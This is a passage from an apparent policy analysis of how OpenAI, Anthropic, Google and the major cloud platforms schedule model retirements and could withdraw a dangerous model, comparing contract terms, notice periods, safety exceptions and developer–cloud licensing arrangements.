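Large customers often want more certainty than the public terms provide. They may ask for a named model to remain available for a year, for longer notice, or for a refund if the developer withdraws it. Both developers' contracts allow such promises. Anthropic's terms permit written amendments signed by both parties. Under OpenAI's terms, the order form, which records a particular purchase, takes priority over the rest of the agreement. A promise in that form to supply a particular model until December would therefore override OpenAI's general right to update the service.

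Outsiders rarely see these documents. OpenAI's standard agreement bars either party from making public statements about the relationship or the agreement without written permission, and both companies protect information that a reader would reasonably recognise as confidential. The public terms therefore give only a partial picture of a developer's freedom to withdraw a model, and may overstate that freedom in the case of the highest-paying customers.

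One negotiated agreement is public because it covers US government purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, approved this version of OpenAI's Services Agreement on 30 April 2026. It shows how a few changes can reverse the answer to the hard case:

| Subject | Public agreement (May 2025) | Government version (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Material reduction in the service | OpenAI notifies the customer, who may leave | Cannot take effect without the government's express consent |
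| Discontinued service | No specific refund | Refund of fees for the unused part |
| Suspension | Legal requirement, violation or "Security Emergency" | Legal requirement or "Security Emergency", for as long as reasonably necessary; a dispute process applies to violations |
| Contract dispute | The parties try to settle it, then go to arbitration | OpenAI must keep performing while the dispute continues |

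The consent requirement deprives OpenAI of the argument that would probably protect it against an ordinary customer. If a model became dangerous, the company could ask the agency to agree to remove it, but the agency might need days to find someone with the authority to consent. Without consent, OpenAI would have to rely on the "Security Emergency" clause, which this version defines the same way as the public one. That clause might cover a model that harms people in ordinary use, but it would be a weak basis for removing a model that only attackers could misuse, since the agency's own work would pose no danger.

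OpenAI might describe the removal as a temporary suspension rather than a reduction in service, but that would become less convincing as the weeks passed. The duty to keep performing during a dispute also makes it harder to switch a model off first and argue later, as a provider normally can. OpenAI could still switch the model off on its own servers, but doing so could put the company in breach a second time.

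The refund clause is much less of an obstacle to withdrawal. It returns the agency's money for a service it can no longer use, but does not let the agency veto the withdrawal. A hospital supplier could reasonably ask for the same protection. Accepting a consent requirement is worse for safety than agreeing to refunds, because customers can use the requirement to delay a withdrawal, whereas a refund only makes the withdrawal more expensive for the developer.

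Developers can amend their public terms fairly quickly. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in the law, and Google's general API terms have similar rules. OpenAI also gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially affect customers, but its updates generally do not apply to order forms signed by both parties before notice. If OpenAI added an emergency withdrawal clause after discovering a danger, many of its largest customers could stay on the old terms until renewal.

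## How much notice developers promise before retiring a model

None of the standard contracts compared above require the developer to keep a particular model available for any length of time. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish notice periods in their documentation, beside the lists of models they are shutting down. They wrote these periods for routine retirements, in which a newer model replaces an older one. The periods also matter in an emergency, because a customer who has planned around six months' notice may argue that the developer had no right to withdraw the model without any.

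| Provider | Models | Minimum notice | Safety exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | Six months | Yes |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants, such as Codex and deep research models, and image models | Three months | Yes |
| OpenAI | Previews | Much shorter, such as two weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days | None stated |
| Google, Gemini API | Stable models | None stated | None stated |

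OpenAI applies its notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It does not define a safety concern or say who decides whether one exists. It also does not limit the exception to dangers from the customer's own use, so the exception would cover a model that only attackers could misuse. The "Security Emergency" clause in OpenAI's contract probably would not cover that case. OpenAI's broadest statement about removing a model for safety is therefore in its documentation, not its contract.

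Anthropic states no exceptions to its promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Read literally, the promise covers even a model that turns out to help people break into power stations. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 without such notice, but the notice period applies only to retirements. Its deprecation history omits the suspension, and its table now lists the model as active, with retirement "not sooner than June 9, 2027". If Anthropic discovered a danger itself, it could likewise suspend the model at once and let the 60 days run during the suspension. Customers would then get the promised notice but couldn't use the model while they moved to another.

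Google gives customers less to plan with. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed the earliest month in which each stable model might shut down. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that was June 2026, a year after their release. The date protected customers of those two models until it passed, but after that they had no published assurance of how much warning they would get.

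### The notice customers received

Subtracting the announcement date from the retirement date shows how closely each company keeps to its minimum.

| Model | Announcement | Retirement | Days of notice | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 60 days |
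| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Six months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | Three months |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber (preview) | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 | About two weeks |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | Six months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | None |

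Anthropic has announced retirements on 11 dates since September 2024, giving at least 60 days' notice each time. The first five notices ranged from 63 to 189 days, but the six since December 2025 have all been between 60 and 62 days. Another notice as long as the six months Opus 3 received therefore seems unlikely. A firm that sells hospital software and buys Claude directly has about two months, which for Opus 4.5 include Christmas, to choose a replacement, rewrite its prompts and have clinicians check the letters the new model writes.

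OpenAI usually gives more notice than its policy requires. The notice for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, is twice the required minimum, but the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is half the minimum.

Google gives the least notice, but it limits the disruption by redirecting requests for the old model to a newer one. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, at the newer model's prices. Sometimes Google gives no notice. It deprecated a preview of its Gemini Embedding 2 model on 6 November and redirected requests the same day, though the replacement was similar enough that customers needed to change only the model name. Tech Dev Notes' *Changelog*, which logs edits to Google's documentation, shows that on about 30 September Google set a shutdown date of 22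 October for three previews of its video model Veo 3.1.

Rerouting could help in an emergency because the developer can withdraw a dangerous model from all customers while most of their software keeps running. But it works only if the new model accepts requests written for the old one. Google warned Gemini 2.5 customers of breaking changes, including the loss of some settings and different rules for function calling, which lets a model use outside tools. Rerouting also carries the same risk as any untested fallback. Without an error message, the hospital's staff might not notice that a different model was drafting their discharge letters.

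### How OpenAI arrived at six months

OpenAI used to give some customers only a few days' notice. On 20 March 2023 it announced that it would shut down four Codex models, which turned plain-language instructions into computer code, on 23 March. Users protested, and OpenAI appears to have relented for at least one model, `code-davinci-002`. Its deprecation list includes that model again in a July 2023 notice, with a new shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

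Notices grew longer and more varied after that. In June 2024, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents, a year's notice. It also closed the model to new customers 11 days after the announcement. Developers could close a model to new customers in the same way if it is dangerous but not urgently so, which would keep the number of users from growing while existing customers switch to other models.

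OpenAI still had no published minimum notice period in April 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, on the possible retirement of the model o3-mini. Sanders said the company generally wanted to give developers a stable experience and "not force them to swap models every few months". A copy of OpenAI's deprecations page with a latest entry of 18 November 2025 has neither notice periods nor a safety exception. OpenAI had added both by August 2026. It was probably already following the new periods in April 2026, when it announced a large batch of shutdowns and gave 92 days' notice for most specialised variants and 184 days for most general models.

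Between August and November, OpenAI changed the policy again, deleting a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance forced an earlier retirement. A customer could have cited that promise if OpenAI withdrew a model without warning when it could have given a day's notice. The deletion makes such a withdrawal easier for OpenAI to defend.

OpenAI also moved image models into the three-month group between August and November. Earlier in 2026, it had given users 182 days' notice for `gpt-image-1.5`. On 10 November, it gave them 92 days' notice for its successor, `gpt-image-2`.

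The periods cover the API and not the ChatGPT app, from which OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o with 15 days' notice.

### Three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, including their smaller "mini" versions, from the API on 14 January 2027. All had been available for more than a year. None is a preview, and they do not resemble OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, so its policy called for keeping them available until April.

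*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's entry gave no reason for the shorter notice. On 30 October, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a shutdown "without required notice". The post had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. The shutdown was still scheduled on 4 December, when Digital Matters published *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

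The shorter notice creates practical problems. Digital Matters warned that the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before answering by default, which can slow responses and break older software that relies on function calling. Customers who fine-tuned one of the old models, or trained it further on their own examples, lose that version on the same day. They cannot repeat the work on a newer model, because OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning to new jobs on 6 January.

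OpenAI may have had a safety or compliance reason that it preferred not to publish. Or it may have wanted the computers for newer models and overlooked its own policy, or decided that the policy did not apply. Customers cannot tell which of these happened, and that is a problem for safety too, because an exception works best if people believe the company uses it only when it has to. OpenAI could protect that belief by saying when it is relying on the exception, even if it withholds the details.

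Short notice can also drive customers towards open models, which nobody can withdraw. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the April shutdowns, one developer called the list "ridiculous" and planned to try open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. If many customers moved to open models, OpenAI's withdrawal of a dangerous model would affect fewer of the people who depend on AI.

### Documentation that changes after customers have read it

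OpenAI has also changed its shutdown notices for individual models. According to the April thread, its email about the shutdowns mistakenly included an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, and OpenAI corrected the error. A speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, disappeared from the list of planned shutdowns and then came back. In August, OpenAI listed it among the models it had shut down on 23 July, but by November OpenAI listed it as still working, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027.

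Some changes to retirement dates give customers more time. OpenAI first gave users of `codex-mini-latest` 60 days' notice, until 16 January 2026, and later moved the date to 12 February.

Both companies also revise old entries. OpenAI now recommends GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, as the replacement for the Codex models of March 2023. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 to users of Sonnet 3.5, which it retired in October 2025, long before Sonnet 5.5 existed. These revisions help a customer who has only just noticed that an old model is gone, but they make the current list an unreliable record of what the company told customers at the time.

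Anthropic has narrowed its promise about emails too. In November 2026, it still said that affected customers would "always be notified by email and in the documentation". By 3 December, it promised emails only to customers with active deployments on the Claude API, its direct service. It told customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, even on platforms that Anthropic operates.

A customer who wants to hold a provider to its policy should therefore save a dated copy. OpenAI now also offers a `shutdown_date` field that software can check automatically, but it helps only with retirements for which OpenAI has already set a date.

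### Whether a customer could enforce the notice period

A notice period binds a provider most securely if it is part of the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms do not include its deprecations page. Google's API terms include its documentation, but Google has not published a minimum notice period that a customer could enforce. OpenAI's customers could rely on its warranty about documentation, though OpenAI could argue that this warranty describes what a service does, not how long it will last.

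If OpenAI's notice periods are part of the contract, so is the exception for safety, and a customer could hardly enforce the six months without it. Any dispute would then be about whether a safety concern had really required a faster timeline. OpenAI would have to show some evidence of one, which would be hard if it had used safety as an excuse to free up computers.

A customer of Anthropic would probably have to rely on promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, American courts sometimes enforce a promise made outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and letting the other side break it would be unjust. Suppose Anthropic retired a model with ten days' notice to save money, and the hospital supplier spent $80,000 on overtime and outside help to replace it in time. The supplier would have to show that it had read the 60-day promise and planned around it, and that having 50 fewer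 days had caused the expense.

Anthropic would answer that a business should not rely on a web page that Anthropic can change at any time, and that its contract supplies the services only "as available". Courts are also reluctant to use the doctrine where two businesses already have a written contract on the subject. The supplier's case would be weak but not hopeless, because it could point out that Anthropic publishes the minimum so that customers can plan, and has kept to it all 11 times.

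A customer who won would be unlikely to get the model back, but might recover some of its extra costs, subject to the contract's limits on damages. Promissory estoppel depends on fairness, so real danger would be a strong defence even though Anthropic has not written a safety exception. Few arbitrators would find it unjust for a company to stop supplying a model that was helping people make weapons. Anthropic could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding a one-sentence safety exception to its page, as OpenAI has done, although a customer who had relied on an earlier version might still object.

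The risk for developers is greater when a large customer copies the notice period into a negotiated order. If the customer's lawyers write "at least six months' notice before any model is retired" and leave out the safety exception, the developer's flexible policy becomes a firm promise. Google Cloud deliberately makes a contractual commitment of this kind for certain listed products, such as its coding assistant Gemini Code Assist. It keeps their deprecated features available for at least the time set in its terms of service. A developer that agrees to do the same for a model should make sure the contract also includes the safety exception.

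### Access after retirement

OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by reserving dedicated capacity, meaning computers set aside for one customer. It publishes no price or conditions and refers interested customers to its sales team. In August, OpenAI defined a shut-down model as one that was "no longer accessible". By November, it defined it as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", which is more consistent with some customers keeping access.

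Dedicated capacity suits a hospital supplier that needs another six months of testing, but it also means OpenAI cannot assume a retired model is out of use. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in GPT-4o in the spring of 2027, OpenAI would have to check which customers were still running it privately, and those customers might have paid for guaranteed access to that exact model. An emergency plan that covered only the models on the public list would leave out these private deployments.

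Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term. It says it regrets retiring models because users lose models they value, researchers can no longer study them, and retirement creates risks for safety and for the models' welfare. It still retires models to make room for new ones, but hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. The commitment does not give customers a right to use a retired model in the meantime.

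Developers can act on incomplete evidence more easily if they keep a withdrawn model's weights, because they can switch the model off for a week, investigate, and switch it back on. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days. If a developer deleted the weights whenever it withdrew a model, a false alarm would destroy a product that may have cost a great deal to train, so managers would have good reason to wait for proof.

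Restoring an old model is harder, because the developer has to find computers for it again and may need to get the software that ran it working again. Storing a dangerous model is also risky, because someone could still steal the weights after every customer has lost access. The developer would have to guard them as carefully as those of a model it still sells.

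## How Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud schedule a model's removal

Anthropic's 60 days' notice applies only on the platforms it operates, which it lists as the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry (the Azure service that sells AI models) and one of the two ways to buy Claude from Google Cloud. Google manages the other way itself and sets the retirement dates for models sold through it, as Amazon does for models on Bedrock.

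The hospital supplier that buys Claude through Bedrock therefore has to follow AWS's schedule, which usually gives it more time. The Bedrock dates below come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026.

| Model | End date on platforms Anthropic operates | End date on Bedrock, most regions | Extra time on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
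| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 121 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 129 days |

The extra months give the supplier's clinicians time to test a replacement. They also let customers keep using a model long after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3 on 21 July 2025, but AWS planned to keep it running in Canada until 27 November 2026, sixteen months later. If someone had found a serious flaw in the model in autumn 2026, Anthropic would have had to ask AWS to remove it.

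### Bedrock's rules before and after 7 September 2026

AWS calls a model "Legacy" once it has a removal date, while Anthropic and OpenAI would call it deprecated. At "End-of-Life", AWS removes the model and requests to it fail. The rules differ for newer models, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

| | Launched before 7 September 2026 | Launched on or after 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum life | 12 months after launch | An "EOL no sooner than" date on the model's information page, where one applies |
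| Notice before removal | At least six months | Six months for most models, 45 days for the rest |
| Price during the notice period | May rise after three months; the developer sets it | No separate rule |
| Exception for safety | None stated | None stated, except for GPT-6.1 Sol |

The 45-day period is shorter than the 60 days Anthropic promises its direct customers. A firm that chose Bedrock for its longer schedules should therefore check which period applies to each new model before building on it.

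Under the older rules, the developer starts the process by moving a model to Legacy, and AWS then tells customers. AWS's six-month minimum limits how soon the process can finish. The developer also sets the price in the second half of the notice period (from 8 January 2027 for Sonnet 4.5). A steep increase would persuade many customers to leave early, but it would be a poor safety measure because an attacker who valued the model enough would pay.

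AWS has not always kept to its six-month minimum. In October 2026 it moved several old Claude models to Legacy in regions where they were still running, and gave customers between 31 and 43 days. Customers in São Paulo, for example, learned on 13 October that Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 would end on 13 November. The higher-price stage could begin on the first day of the notice, although AWS promises three months before it. Both models were more than two years old and had already been removed from most other places, so the short notice may have surprised few people. But it shows that AWS can give Bedrock customers less than a stated minimum for ordinary commercial reasons.

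Under both sets of rules, new customers cannot start using a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. If the hospital supplier kept an old model only as a fallback and never sent it requests, AWS might have cut off access by the time the main model failed. AWS also does not automatically move customers to a replacement.

After a model's end date, some customers can keep using it through what AWS calls a "private arrangement between you and the provider". The provider is the model's developer, so Anthropic would know who these customers were and could contact them directly in an emergency, which it could not do with ordinary Bedrock customers.

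Removing a model from Bedrock can take a lot of work. AWS offers Sonnet 4.5 in 31 regions, though Opus 4.1 is in only three. Bedrock also has two entry points for software, and some models have a different name at each. DeepSeek-V3.1 is `deepseek.v3-v1:0` at one and `deepseek.v3.1` at the other. An engineer who blocked only the first name would leave the model available under the second.

Under AWS's lifecycle rules, a model "will not reach EOL" (end of life) before its "no sooner than" date. The description of this date includes no exception for dangerous models. The suspension of Fable 5 did not break the rule, because a suspended model has not reached end of life. If a model could never safely return, AWS would have to either retire it early or keep it listed for months while nobody could use it. Customers might fairly ask for refunds in either case.

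### GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's safety exception

Unlike other models on Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no separate minimum life there. It follows OpenAI's own lifecycle, which AWS says includes the notice period and "exceptions for safety or compliance".

This is the clearest published right to withdraw a model quickly from a partner-operated platform. AWS does not say who decides that a safety concern exists, but the policy is OpenAI's, so presumably OpenAI decides and AWS removes the model. A customer who reads the rules beforehand cannot easily claim that AWS promised to keep the model regardless.

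The arrangement also makes Bedrock customers depend on a page that OpenAI writes, not AWS. OpenAI has already loosened the terms on that page once, and it has given GPT-4o users less notice than the page called for. Either could now affect a customer whose only contract is with AWS. That seems a reasonable risk to accept for a workable safety exception, but customers would be better protected if the exception covered only safety and AWS itself guaranteed the ordinary notice.

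For every other model, the lifecycle rules do not tie AWS's schedule to a developer's safety decision. If Anthropic added a safety exception to its own retirement policy, the hospital supplier's rights on Bedrock would not change.

### Azure's emergency retirement

When Azure launches a generally available model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later. As of May 2026, Microsoft's policy is to close the model to new customers after 12 months and email existing ones at least 60 days before retirement. A replacement becomes available for testing about 90 days before retirement, or about 30 days before for customers with reserved capacity.

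Many of the newest models no longer get 18 months. In a schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had 18 months each, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had about a year. Microsoft allows a shorter period where a model's provider sets one. It tells customers that they cannot get individual extensions.

The effect of a model's retirement depends on how the customer buys the model. For standard deployments, in which customers share capacity and pay for what they use, Azure automatically moves software to the replacement, region by region. Customers can choose to move as soon as a new default version appears, to wait until retirement, or never to move, in which case their software stops working at retirement.

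On Azure, customers must upgrade their own provisioned deployments, which run on reserved capacity. They can either ask Azure to move traffic to the new model over 20 to 30 minutes without an interruption, or run the old and new models side by side while they test. Firms tend to reserve capacity for their most important software, so this work falls on the customers who most need continuity.

Automatic upgrades, like Google's rerouting, could keep most standard customers' software working in an emergency, but they are normally slow. When Azure retired two versions of GPT-4o at the end of March 2026, it planned to start upgrades on 9 March, three weeks earlier. To remove a model within hours, Azure would need to upgrade customers much faster and have enough spare computers in every region to run the replacement.

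Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if the model has "compliance or security issues". It calls this an emergency retirement, gives no minimum notice period for it, and refers customers to the Azure terms for details.

Whether this right covers the hard case depends on what counts as a security issue. A flaw that let outsiders read other customers' prompts would clearly qualify. A model that could help people break into power stations creates a security problem for the public, so Microsoft could reasonably invoke the right. A model that could help people make pathogens fits less well, unless a law or a safety framework made that danger a compliance issue. Adding the word "safety", as OpenAI does in its own policy, would remove most of this doubt.

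Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and holds the right to remove them from it. If OpenAI found a model dangerous, it could retire it from its own API under its safety exception, but Azure customers would keep access until Microsoft removed it too. Microsoft might also remove a model before OpenAI does. A private agreement between the two companies could oblige one to follow the other, but Azure's published policy does not mention such a duty.

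Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and can switch the model off directly. Microsoft applies its lifecycle policy to partners' models as well as its own, so its emergency right appears to cover Claude. Either company could then stop the model without the other, which is the safest arrangement on any of the three clouds.

Microsoft's June schedule gave 19 October 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic retired the model on 5 August and applies its dates to Foundry. A customer who planned around Microsoft's date would have been 75 days late. The schedule also classed every Claude model as a preview, and Microsoft promises only 30 days' notice for previews, half of what Anthropic promises.

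Azure can also remove a model before its developer does. In a question on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site, a customer complained that Azure planned to retire OpenAI's video model Sora 2 on 2 June 2026, though OpenAI would support it until 24 September. The customer knew of no other video model on Foundry. Later in the month the question was posted, Microsoft's schedule listed retirement dates of 15 July and 15 September for the model's two versions. Microsoft had apparently postponed the retirement, but both dates were still earlier than OpenAI's.

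### Google's partner models

Google Cloud sells other companies' models on Vertex AI, its platform for building AI software. The introduction to its list of partner models due for removal, *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, says the dates give customers time to test and migrate. It does not say how much time, or mention an exception for dangerous models.

Google Cloud's notice periods have varied. On 23 February 2026, four days after Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Haiku 3, Google announced that it would shut the model down on 23 August. That was six months' notice, about four months more than Anthropic gave its direct customers. The previous year, Google Cloud gave users of Mistral Nemo, a small model from the French company Mistral, only 51 days. In both cases, existing customers could keep using the model until the shutdown, but new customers could not start using it.

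Google schedules the removal of its own models more regularly. It usually sets a retirement date when it releases a stable version of Gemini, and Google Cloud blocks new access one month before that date. The block prevents new customers from building on a model in its last weeks, but it would do little in an emergency because existing customers account for nearly all the use.

A hospital supplier that wants Claude from Google Cloud can choose between an offering in which Anthropic controls the model's removal and one in which Google does. The two products have almost the same name, so a purchasing department could easily pick one without noticing that it had also chosen who controls removal.

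### The general cloud agreements

These schedules fall under broader agreements that cover everything a cloud company sells. Cloud companies revise those agreements often, and a large customer may have negotiated its own version, but the standard versions had a similar structure in 2025.

The AWS Customer Agreement promised 12 months' notice before AWS discontinued material functionality of a service that a customer was using. AWS did not have to give that notice if waiting would create a security or intellectual property problem for AWS or its services, impose an economic or technical burden, or break the law. Google Cloud's terms also promised 12 months' notice, unless Google supplied a materially similar replacement or needed to comply with the law, address a material security risk or avoid a substantial burden. The Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement promised notice before Microsoft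 removed a material feature, except for previews or when security, legal or system performance considerations required it to move faster.

A year is much longer than the notice these companies give for models. The companies evidently don't consider removing one model to be the loss of a service or of its material functionality. A customer could object that the model is the only part of Bedrock its software uses, but AWS would answer that Bedrock is the service and that dozens of other models remain. AWS probably has the better argument, since it publishes the shorter notice periods where customers can read them before they buy.

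Google's deprecation commitment covers only listed services and features, and Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* applies the same limit to Vertex AI. Google gave a year's notice, from 24 June 2025 to 24 June 2026, before removing a module from its software development kit, but users of Mistral Nemo got less than two months' notice of the model's removal.

If a court did apply the 12 months to a model, a provider's ability to withdraw a dangerous model sooner would depend on the exceptions. Google's exception for a material security risk does not specify whose security, so it could cover a danger to the public. AWS's exception protects AWS and its services, so it may not cover such a danger, and the same is true of Anthropic's ground of "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". AWS could instead cite the economic or technical burden of constantly monitoring a dangerous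 model. A government order would satisfy the legal exception in all three agreements.

The table shows who could act first on each platform.

| Platform and model | Who can withdraw the model at once | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic | No exception in its retirement policy, but the 60 days do not prevent a suspension |
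| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, and apparently Microsoft | Microsoft's emergency retirement |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Emergency retirement for compliance or security issues |
| Most models on Bedrock | AWS | Exceptions in its general agreement |
| GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | AWS, presumably when OpenAI decides | OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance |
| Partner models that Google manages | Google | Exceptions in its general terms |

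On the partner-operated platforms, a developer that discovers a danger in its model has no published right to make the cloud company act, except probably in the case of GPT-6.1 Sol. The cloud company can usually find some basis for removing the model if it wants to, but the developer has to persuade it to do so quickly, on evidence the developer may be reluctant to share.

### The many end dates of GPT-4o

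OpenAI released GPT-4o in three main versions, each with several retirement dates. Azure's regional standard deployments run in one chosen region. Its other base deployments include those with reserved capacity and those that distribute requests across a wider area or worldwide.

| GPT-4o version | OpenAI's API | Azure, regional standard | Azure, other base deployments | Azure, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
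| 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | No date listed |
| 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | No date listed |

These are scheduled dates. The Azure dates come from Microsoft's policy and schedule of May and June 2026, and the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's deprecation lists of August and November.

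Microsoft's lifecycle policy says the two older versions retired on 31 March 2026, but its June schedule still listed both as deprecated, with a retirement date of 1 October. Microsoft's original notice, which a customer copied into Microsoft Learn's *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, said that both versions would end in March, without distinguishing between kinds of base deployment.

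According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the March date applies only to standard deployments, which resolves most of the conflict. Microsoft seems to have first planned to end every base deployment in March, then given the other types another six months. That would also explain why Microsoft left GPT-4o out of a list of retired models in May, when many customers could still use it. On regional standard deployments, customers with automatic upgrades had already moved to GPT-5.1, which Azure had not previously offered on those terms.

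The dates for fine-tuned models also changed. In a February post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for fine-tuned deployments and promised that existing customers could train new versions until at least 31 September 2026, a date that does not exist. By May, Microsoft had moved the end of training to no earlier than 1 April 2027 and the end of deployments to 1 October 2027. These later dates appear in both the policy and the June schedule, so they are the ones to use.

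According to a reply on Microsoft Learn (2026), customers who find two retirement dates for a model should check their own deployment in Foundry, where Microsoft occasionally updates the date. Software can also check a model's status automatically, but "Deprecated" means one thing in Microsoft's documentation and another in the data that software reads. A model that the documentation calls "Deprecated" still works, and its status in the data is "Deprecating". In the data, "Deprecated" means that the model has already retired, so a script that treated it as an early warning would raise the alarm only after the model had stopped working.

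Fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version stay available the longest. OpenAI retires them along with the base model on 14 January 2027, but on Azure they can run for more than eight months longer, and existing customers can keep making new ones until at least April. Microsoft said in a February post that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and its smaller "mini" version.

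Further training changes how a model behaves but usually leaves most of its underlying abilities in place. If researchers discovered in the summer of 2027 that GPT-4o could be made to do something dangerous, these further-trained copies could well share the problem. OpenAI would have shut the model down on its standard API months earlier. To shut down the copies on Azure, it would have to persuade Microsoft to use its emergency right, even though Microsoft had promised customers access until October.

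## What developers and cloud companies agree between themselves

If OpenAI withdrew a model, an agreement that customers cannot read would determine whether Microsoft had to remove it too. Every partner-operated platform depends on a contract of this kind. To cover withdrawals, the contract has to settle whether the developer can demand removal or only request it, how many hours the cloud company has to comply, and whether the company can keep offering the model if it thinks the developer is exaggerating the danger.

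The contract also needs to distinguish between switching a model off and deleting the cloud company's copy of the weights. Blocking requests stops misuse through the platform, but someone could still steal the weights, or an engineer could turn the model back on by mistake. Deleting the copy removes both risks. The developer could still supply the model again from its own copy after a false alarm, though copying it back into every region would take time.

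Very little of this is public.

| Question | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Bedrock | GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | Microsoft | AWS | AWS |
| May the developer demand its removal? | Confidential | Confidential, though AWS removed Fable 5 when Anthropic asked | Presumably, under OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance |
| How fast must the cloud company act? | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
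| May the cloud company refuse and carry on? | Confidential, but its licence runs through 2032 | Confidential | Confidential |
| Must it delete the weights? | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |

The removal of Fable 5 from Bedrock is weak evidence of what AWS has promised, because Anthropic was obeying a government order that AWS could hardly ignore. AWS might respond differently to a request based only on Anthropic's judgement.

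### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has wider rights than an ordinary reseller. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the two companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. According to their joint announcement, Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights and the code for running models. In April 2026 OpenAI announced an amendment that kept the 2032 date but made the licence non-exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, although new products will normally reach Azure first.

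If OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons, Microsoft could probably keep serving it until its licence expires, unless a confidential clause forbids this. A fixed-term licence does not normally end early because the owner stops its own sales of the product. Microsoft already plans to run fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on Azure for months after OpenAI shuts the model down, but because this is a routine retirement, it shows only that OpenAI's ordinary retirement dates do not bind Microsoft.

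The full agreement may well contain conditions about safety. The October 2025 announcement mentioned safety guardrails, but only for Microsoft's rights to models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work). It did not say what the guardrails were or who would decide whether they were adequate.

If the evidence of danger were clear, a written warning from OpenAI would put Microsoft under heavy pressure to stop offering the model. If someone later used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims' lawyers would cite that warning first. Microsoft is more likely to resist when the evidence is ambiguous, for instance if OpenAI's testers found a dangerous ability that Microsoft's testers could not reproduce.

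Microsoft also builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including its Copilot assistants. Removing a model from the list that Azure offers to software firms would not necessarily remove it from those products, so OpenAI would have to ask about them as well.

### OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon

OpenAI has also begun to distribute its products through Amazon. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, reports that in February 2026 AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The reported terms do not cover what happens if OpenAI wants a model removed, so the best public evidence on that point remains Bedrock's lifecycle rule for GPT-6.1 Sol.

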